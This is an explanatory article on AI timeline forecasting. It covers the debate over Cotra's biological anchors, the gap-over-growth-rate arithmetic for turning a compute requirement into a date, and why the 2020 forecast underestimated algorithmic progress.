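The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a broader objection, which Astral Codex Ten summarizes. Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's Law, the steady fall in the price of computing, would continue indefinitely. If it does, developers eventually get enough compute for any anchor, even the evolution anchor, so the choice of anchors and weights hardly matters. That is a good argument about whether the compute will arrive but a weaker one about when. At fivefold growth a year, the 13 OOM between the lifetime and evolution anchors would take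 nearly 19 years to cross. The retrospective replies that continued growth is one background assumption among many, but agrees with the more general point that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs. (The input that mattered most turned out to be the rate of algorithmic progress.)

### Whether the anchors carry any information

Yudkowsky's main objection is that none of the anchors is evidence about AI, so combining them cannot help, however wide the range around each. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will match it once computers can draw 20 watts, because AI systems use energy differently from brains. AI systems also use computation differently. Yudkowsky writes that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock", since the comparison looks better for computation only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

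Yudkowsky cites a 1988 forecast by Moravec, who estimated the brain's speed at 1e13 operations per second and expected computers to reach that speed, and AI to match people, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky says Moravec lacked information about how much computing power AI needs at a given level of knowledge, which no graph of hardware provides.

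Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Cotra's forecast, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. According to Alexander's account, Karnofsky would take an anchor based on watts seriously if AI performance improved steadily with power use, if insect-like abilities had appeared at roughly insect levels of power, and if no better measure existed. Computation roughly meets those conditions, but power does not. The anchors' relevance therefore depends on an observed relationship between compute and performance, so it can be tested.

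Alexander gives a comic version of Yudkowsky's objection. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space, extrapolates the growth of ships until they are as large as the Moon, and forecasts spaceships in 2052. Making ships bigger does not get them into space, but extra computation can partly replace knowledge. A programmer who doesn't know how to design a mind could in principle rerun evolution, and one who doesn't know how to play Go could search every possible game. It is unclear how far this substitution works at realistic scales.

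Chess gives mixed evidence on whether hardware or software matters more. In a comment that Alexander reproduces, Paul Christiano estimates that modern chess software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, while modern hardware would have made the winner's compute more than 1,000 times cheaper. By that measure, hardware contributed much more. But Christiano adds that the 1995 software could hardly reach 2015 performance on any amount of hardware. The anchors are of little use for predicting timing if the right ideas mostly come long after there is enough compute. They are much more informative if ideas tend to arrive soon after the compute that makes them useful, as the researcher Carl Shulman argues in the same discussion.

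Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, concedes many of the criticisms and defends a more modest use of the anchors. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI through one giant run of trial and error, as the anchors imagine. But by the time such a run is affordable, developers will have had decades to find something better, so it would be surprising if they still had nothing. On this basis he puts the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, and finds anything from 25% to 75% defensible. Cotra makes a similar point in a passage quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, saying that by the time the highlighted route is affordable, somebody may well succeed by that route "or any cheaper route". That would make the forecast's probabilities too low, but Cotra thinks other distortions make them too high, and treats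 the probabilities as central estimates.

The true value may be far below this upper bound. Karnofsky accepts this, and says that the anchors shouldn't change the mind of someone who expects transformative AI soon for unrelated reasons.

Yudkowsky's dialogue also includes an objection from an imaginary spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, who points out that he calls the estimate both uninformative and predictably too high. An estimate known to be too high is an upper bound, and so it is informative. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice to that", but he maintains that the anchors provide very little information. He thinks for other reasons that Cotra's dates are too late.

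Yudkowsky also doubts that the anchors provide even a bound, since that would require the method to work at that scale. In 2021 he suspected that a scaled-up GPT design would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, while Karnofsky thought something close to that design would probably work. Developers have since scaled deep learning well beyond GPT-4, and according to Astral Codex Ten the scaling laws have mostly held, which favours Karnofsky's view. But the test is not clean, because today's models also use techniques such as reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts designs. Yudkowsky had named mixture-of-experts as an example of an advance that would cut the compute required.

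*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* accepts the framework but questions whether it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much, because the combined distribution covers more than 20 OOM. A comparison with near-total ignorance supports this. Suppose someone ignores the anchors' positions and weights and spreads probability evenly in log space over 22 OOM, the width Cotra has given for the answer, starting at the cut-off of 1e23 FLOP. Their median is 1e34 FLOP, compared with 3e34 for the mixture, and their chance that 1e30 FLOP is enough is 32%, compared with 18%. The anchors' positions therefore roughly halve the chance of a low requirement and barely change the median. The 22 OOM range is more informative, and its upper end depends on the evolution anchor, so the anchors mostly contribute the kind of bound that Karnofsky describes.

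Yudkowsky suggests a way to use the anchors for readers who insist on having them. He places the compute requirement on a scale between evolution, which he puts at 1e43 operations, and running a single brain. In 1960, he argues, researchers with unlimited computing power could have done little better than rerun evolution. Gradient descent, the method that trains today's networks, lowered the requirement by about 10 OOM to near 1e33 FLOP, about 30 times below the mixture's median. Further discoveries should lower it again, so the weights would shift towards the low anchors every year instead of staying fixed. He does not recommend using this scheme to predict a date, because some researchers may already know of improvements that nobody outside their laboratories has seen.

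## Turning required compute into a date

Cotra's mixture of anchors describes how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. To turn that into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how fast developers' compute is growing. In this forecast, the growth rate caused more of the error, even though it was uncertain by a factor of only a few and the compute requirement by many orders of magnitude.

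### The gap divided by the growth rate

If growth is steady,

years to go = gap in OOM ÷ growth in OOM per year.

The gap in OOM is log₁₀ of the required compute minus log₁₀ of the compute already available. A requirement of 1e35 FLOP and a largest training run of 1e23 FLOP leave a gap of 12 OOM. Growth of 10x a year closes 1 OOM a year, and growth of 3.6x a year closes log₁₀ 3.6 = 0.56 OOM a year.

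The growth rate is a product of four factors:

growth = spending × FLOP per dollar × length of the run × algorithmic progress.

Spending here means the money that companies put into chips and data centres. Spending, the price of computing and the length of a run determine physical compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance. Multiplying it by the growth in physical compute gives the growth in effective compute. Astral Codex Ten gives Epoch AI's estimates as 3.6x a year for physical compute and 3.0x for algorithms, or 10.7x in total. In OOM, that is 0.56 + 0.48 = 1.03 (the totals are slightly off because the inputs are rounded).

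It is easy to count a factor twice. Better algorithms can be counted as lowering the compute requirement each year or as raising the supply of effective compute, but a calculation should include only one of these. If "spending" means the cost of the run itself, it already reflects the run's length, so run length should not be a separate factor.

| Gap | 2.4x a year | 3.6x a year | 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
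| 6 OOM | 16 years | 11 years | 6 years |
| 9 OOM | 24 years | 16 years | 9 years |
| 12 OOM | 32 years | 22 years | 12 years |
| 15 OOM | 39 years | 27 years | 15 years |

An error of 3 OOM in the compute requirement moves the date by 5 years if compute grows 3.6x a year and by 3 years if it grows 10.7x a year, however far away the date is. The effect of an error in the growth rate increases with time. Someone who assumes algorithmic progress of 1.3x a year when it is 3.0x underestimates effective compute by 0.36 OOM after one year, 1.8 OOM after five and 7.3 OOM after twenty. The twenty-year error is larger than the distance between Cotra's medium-horizon and evolution anchors.

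### Cotra's inputs and the median of 2052

Cotra expected companies to increase their spending quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. In Epoch AI's summary of the assumptions for 2025 to 2100, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of compute halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by 6 OOM. Algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement roughly every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

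These inputs are enough to roughly reproduce the result. The table starts from a $1 billion run in 2025 and Cotra's 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar. It assumes that algorithmic progress halves the required compute every three years from 2020.

| | 2025 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $510 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4e17 | 4e20 |
| Physical compute | 4e26 FLOP | 2e32 FLOP |
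| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | 3.2x | 1,000x |
| Effective compute | 1.3e27 FLOP | 2e35 FLOP |

The simplified model of the anchors gives each one a spread of 4 OOM. Its median requirement is 2e35 FLOP, which effective compute reaches in 2050. Cotra's own calculation has a median date of 2052, with an 8% chance that the compute is affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

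In this forecast, effective compute grows about 2.4x a year until spending reaches its limit around 2042. After that it grows about 1.7x a year, because spending can then grow only as fast as GDP, whose growth Cotra puts at 3% a year. The average from 2025 to 2050 is 2.1x a year.

The forecast of physical compute for 2025 turned out well, partly by luck. The inputs multiply to 4e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that July, used 5e26. At $2 per chip-hour, Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours cost about $490 million, half of what Cotra expected the largest run to cost, but each dollar bought about 2.5 times as many FLOP as she expected. These errors of −0.3 and +0.4 orders of magnitude nearly cancelled.

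Epoch AI later averaged the probabilities from Cotra's forecast and four other models, giving Cotra's half of the total weight. The other models' probabilities of transformative AI by 2050 were between 8% and 25%. The combined forecast had a 27% probability by 2050 and a median of 2089, 37 years later than Cotra's. Adding models that put most of their probability after 2100 can move the median of a combined forecast a long way.

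### The spread in the date when both inputs are uncertain

Call the gap G, the growth rate g and the number of years t. The compute is sufficient after t years if G is no larger than g × t. Suppose G and g are independent and normally distributed, with means μ_G and μ_g and standard deviations σ_G and σ_g. Then G − g × t is also normal, with a mean of μ_G − μ_g t and a variance of σ_G² + σ_g² t². The chance that it is zero or less is

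P(enough compute within t years) = Φ((μ_g t − μ_G) / √(σ_G² + σ_g² t²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. (The formula allows for negative growth rates, which are too unlikely to matter in the example below.)

The two errors under the square root are σ_G from the gap, which is constant, and σ_g t from the rate, which grows every year. With a spread of 3 OOM in the gap and 0.2 OOM a year in the rate, they are equal after 15 years, and the error from the rate is larger after that.

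Take a gap of 12 ± 3 OOM and a rate of 0.8 ± 0.2 OOM a year, which is between 4x and 10x.

| Uncertain inputs | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap only | 10.2 years | 15 years | 19.8 years |
| Rate only | 11.4 years | 15 years | 22.1 years |
| Both | 9.3 years | 15 years | 24.1 years |

Uncertainty about the gap alone gives a symmetric range. Uncertainty about the rate skews the range late, because the gap is divided by the rate. Raising the rate from 0.8 to 1.0 shortens the wait from 15 years to 12, but lowering it to 0.6 lengthens the wait to 20. With both inputs uncertain, the 90% point is 9 years after the median and the 10% point is less than 6 years before it.

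The formula treats the rate as one unknown number that applies to every year. If a simulation instead draws a new rate independently for each year, the high and low years tend to cancel, and the error after 15 years is 0.2 × √15 = 0.8 OOM instead of 3. This understates the error because the yearly errors are correlated, since a forecaster who has misjudged how hard algorithmic research is will misjudge it in every year.

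### Why the 2020 forecast came out late

In 2025 John Crox compared Epoch AI's data with the growth assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who built on Cotra's model in 2023. Astral Codex Ten uses that comparison to explain the miss. Both forecasters were close on spending and on the price of compute, but both ignored run length and assumed that algorithmic progress was about 1.3x a year instead of 3.0x. According to the retrospective, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. That is a shortfall of 0.47 OOM a year, and algorithmic progress accounts for 0.36 of it, or about three quarters.

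Cotra's inputs imply roughly the 3.6x figure for 2020 to 2025. Cotra expected the largest run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020 and $1 billion in 2025, which is growth of about 2.2x a year. Multiplying by 1.32 for falling prices and 1.3 for better algorithms gives 3.7x. After 2025 Cotra's inputs imply only 2.4x, and Crox puts the growth in Davidson's model at about 2.5x, so both forecasts are further below the trend than they would be at 3.6x.

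Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who took six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7x efficiency gain per year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with one halving every two to three and a half years. She reasoned that large groups of researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark, while nobody can yet do that for transformative AI, which may also depend on progress in several separate areas.

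Going from the true 3.0x to the measured 1.7x lowered the estimate by 0.25 OOM a year, and slowing the measured rate to 1.3x lowered it by another 0.11. Using the study's figure unchanged would have fixed less than a third of the error. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between tasks. It is slower on easy tasks such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found the simple improvements.

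Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress in the reconstruction above, to 3.0x a year from 2020, moves the date from 2050 to 2033. The 4e26 FLOP of 2025 is then equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP, which leaves a gap of 6.3 OOM to 2e35, and effective compute grows 5.6x a year. Using Epoch AI's figures for the other factors as well brings the date forward only two more years, to 2031.

Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives about 2030 instead of 2040. Astral Codex Ten attributes the change to Epoch AI's growth figures, but in Crox's calculation faster growth alone moves the date only to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate perhaps 2.5% of AI research tasks, and put their effective compute at about 1e27 FLOP in 2022 terms. Davidson's model uses a curve to relate effective compute to the share of tasks that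 AI can automate. With Crox's estimates, full automation is about 5 OOM further along that curve, at 2e32 FLOP instead of 1e36. The lower requirement alone moves the date to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. The 2.5% is a judgement, and Crox also tried values from 1% to 10%.

Since 2024, reasoning models have gained ability by using more compute when they answer a question. Training compute doesn't measure this, and none of the four factors covers it. Astral Codex Ten considers the gain probably too small, in orders of magnitude, to be a major cause of the miss.

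### Growth rates as fixed numbers

Two years after Cotra's forecast, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than it assumed. He also made the more general criticism, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, that the forecast was overconfident because inputs such as the halving time of compute prices were single numbers instead of distributions that change over time. All the spread in Cotra's dates comes from uncertainty about the required compute.

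The simplified model of the anchors shows how much this matters for early dates. With Cotra's spending and prices and a three-year halving time for algorithms, effective compute reaches 9e28 FLOP in 2030, and the chance that this is enough is 11%, near the published 8%. If algorithms improve 3.0x a year instead, the chance is 33%. A forecaster in 2020 who gave the faster rate a one-in-four chance would have reported

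0.75 × 11% + 0.25 × 33% ≈ 17%.

That forecaster could still have thought 1.3x the most likely rate, but using only a single best guess left out about a third of the probability of an early arrival. It is the same error as putting single best guesses into the Drake equation.

Cotra let readers change the inputs and said which ones she trusted least. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that she had spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. A formal test that varied each input over its plausible range would have shown that an input with very little research behind it could move the median by 17 years.

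### Inputs from a forecasting tournament

Other forecasters did not do better as a group. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. About 30 of them answered each of three questions that correspond to inputs in Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their median answers into the model and left its compute requirement unchanged.

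| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 in 2025 (2022 update) | 7e17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the requirement through algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the compute is affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
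| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median date | 2050 | About 2090 |

The superforecasters' price and spending figures imply that physical compute grows 1.3x a year, compared with 1.7x for Cotra's. Over 25 years, that is growth of 2.7 OOM instead of 6.0. Their starting point, the cost of the largest run times FLOP per dollar, was also 2.2 OOM lower. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their forecast answered a question about image recognition. Cotra's model also limits the total gain from algorithms, so faster progress can't make up for slow growth in physical compute.

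Some of these forecasts were wrong almost immediately. GPT-4's final training run cost about $50 million in 2022, so developers had probably passed the superforecasters' figure for 2024 while the tournament was still running. The number of FLOP a dollar bought in 2023 was already outside their 90% range. Many of them had estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor, whereas Cotra had worked backwards from how much companies would be willing to pay for a transformative model.

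Hadshar warns that the 2090 median isn't what the superforecasters believed. They probably wouldn't have accepted Cotra's model. In a survey at the end, they gave transformative AI, defined by economic growth above 15% a year, a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. Cotra had meanwhile moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

Assumptions about compute growth matter more when the requirement is further above today's training runs. If the requirement is only 2 OOM above them, the wait is about two years at 10.7x growth a year and about seven at 2x. Under Cotra's distribution, the same difference in growth changes the date by decades.

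### How well anyone can measure algorithmic progress

The calculation now depends heavily on the estimate that algorithmic progress is 3.0x a year, which is uncertain. The estimate comes from comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same performance. A 2025 research note argues that selection bias can distort such comparisons, because developers' choice of how much compute to use may depend on how good their algorithms are. If the developers with the best algorithms in a given year also train the largest models, some of the gain from their algorithms is mistaken for a gain from compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they use their better algorithms to train with less compute, the estimate is too high.

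In a simple simulation, the distortion reached a factor of 4 in either direction. Applying experimental results to the real data gave weak evidence that the published estimate is too high by a factor of 9.

The effect of a factor-of-4 error on the date depends on which quantity is wrong. Progress of 3.0x a year compounds to 243x over five years. If that total is four times too high, the true gain is 61x, or 2.3x a year, and a gap of 12 OOM takes 13 years to cross instead of 12. If the yearly rate in OOM is four times too high, the true rate is 3.0 to the power ¼, or 1.3x a year, and the gap takes 18 years. In that case Cotra's assumption would have been right, but the steady fall in the cost of reaching a given performance would need another explanation.

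Algorithmic gains may also fail to transfer between models of different types or sizes. Some improvements, such as finely tuned training settings, help one family of models but not the next. Others help only at scale, like the transformer design, which does worse than older networks when both are small. The first kind leads to overestimates of algorithmic progress, and the second to underestimates.

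### Growth that speeds up or slows down

Dividing the gap by a single growth rate assumes that growth continues unchanged, but spending cannot grow exponentially for long. Training runs cannot keep getting longer either, since a run lasting many years would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates when runs will reach their maximum length by randomly sampling a trend in run length and a maximum, calculating when the trend reaches the maximum, and repeating this to get a range of dates.

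Chips and power matter more. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the computing power of a frontier training system will have grown about 160-fold in four years, from the 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 to 400,000 or more much faster chips at a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. That is 3.55x a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. The article forecasts slower growth after 2028.

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy models how growth in effective compute could speed up. It estimates that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 4 OOM more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. That increase would take ten years at 2.5x a year, the rate Crox finds in the model's starting assumptions. According to Astral Codex Ten's review, Davidson predicted about three years, which requires average growth of more than 20x a year. Growth accelerates in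 the model because investors spend more once they see what AI can do, and because AI systems do part of the research. Adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

The model also makes algorithmic progress depend on research effort instead of treating it as a separate trend. In Crox's version, each doubling of research inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so when inputs grow 2.4x a year, efficiency grows 2.4^1.25 = 3.0x. If input growth fell to 1.5x a year, efficiency growth would fall to 1.7x. A shortage of money or chips therefore slows physical compute and algorithms together. This positive correlation gives the distribution of dates a longer late tail than independent factors would.

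If the rate can change, the size of the gap may also have almost no effect on the date. Suppose the first order of magnitude takes one year, and each later one takes either 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

| Gap | Each OOM takes 10% less time | Constant | Each OOM takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOM | 4.7 years | 6 years | 7.7 years |
| 12 OOM | 7.2 years | 12 years | 21 years |
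| 20 OOM | 8.8 years | 20 years | 57 years |

If the first order of magnitude of compute growth takes one year and each subsequent one takes 10% less time than the last, the total time never exceeds ten years, however large the gap. The assumption of acceleration therefore largely determines the date, whatever the estimated requirement. If growth decelerates, the requirement affects the date more than it would under constant growth. A few years of data are rarely enough to distinguish a 10% speed-up per order of magnitude from constant growth.

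The AI Futures Project's model puts probability distributions on inputs like these and simulates many futures. It uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute at which AI would replace a company's human programmers. A substantial share of the simulations have no runaway acceleration, and the modellers have reported a 90th-percentile date for superintelligence after 2100. The gap-over-rate formula produces the same skew toward late dates, and slowing growth makes it longer.

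Its predecessor, the timeline models behind the scenario *AI 2027*, drew long criticism from titotal (2025) in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal wrote that an updated version addressed some objections but that most still applied. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, accepted some of the objections and, after corrections to the model, moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025.

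AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* shows how changes in growth shift a forecast date. Progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Stretching the scenario's timetable by that ratio puts its rapid takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Also allowing for slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

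The same division works in units other than FLOP. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. That length was doubling every 170 days, so it would reach one month after four years, which is 8.6 doublings or a gap of about 2.6 OOM. This version doesn't require converting compute to ability, but its author wasn't very confident in it, because compute growth would probably start to slow near the end of the four years, while progress in task length might accelerate.

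The next table applies slower and faster growth to the median requirement of 2e35 FLOP. After six years of algorithmic progress at 3.0x per year, GPT-6 Astra's 1e27 FLOP is equivalent to 7e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 5.4 OOM below the median requirement at the end of 2026.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to go | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7x a year throughout | 5.3 | Early 2032 |
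| Physical compute slows to 1.5x a year after 2028 | 7.2 | Early 2034 |
| Research inputs also slow to 1.5x a year after 2028 | 10.5 | Mid-2037 |
| Twice as many OOM a year from now on | 2.6 | Mid-2029 |

The last row shows a hypothetical acceleration, like the one Davidson's model produces once AI systems do part of the research. Half the growth rate would have to come from sources other than hardware, since doubling the growth rate of physical compute would mean multiplying it by 13 each year.

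Ruling out amounts of compute that developers have already tried also affects the date. The simplified model gives a 16% chance that 7e29 FLOP would have been enough, and removing that probability raises the median requirement by about 1.2 OOM. This delays the date by 14 months at growth of 10.7x a year, and by three years in the slowest row of the table.
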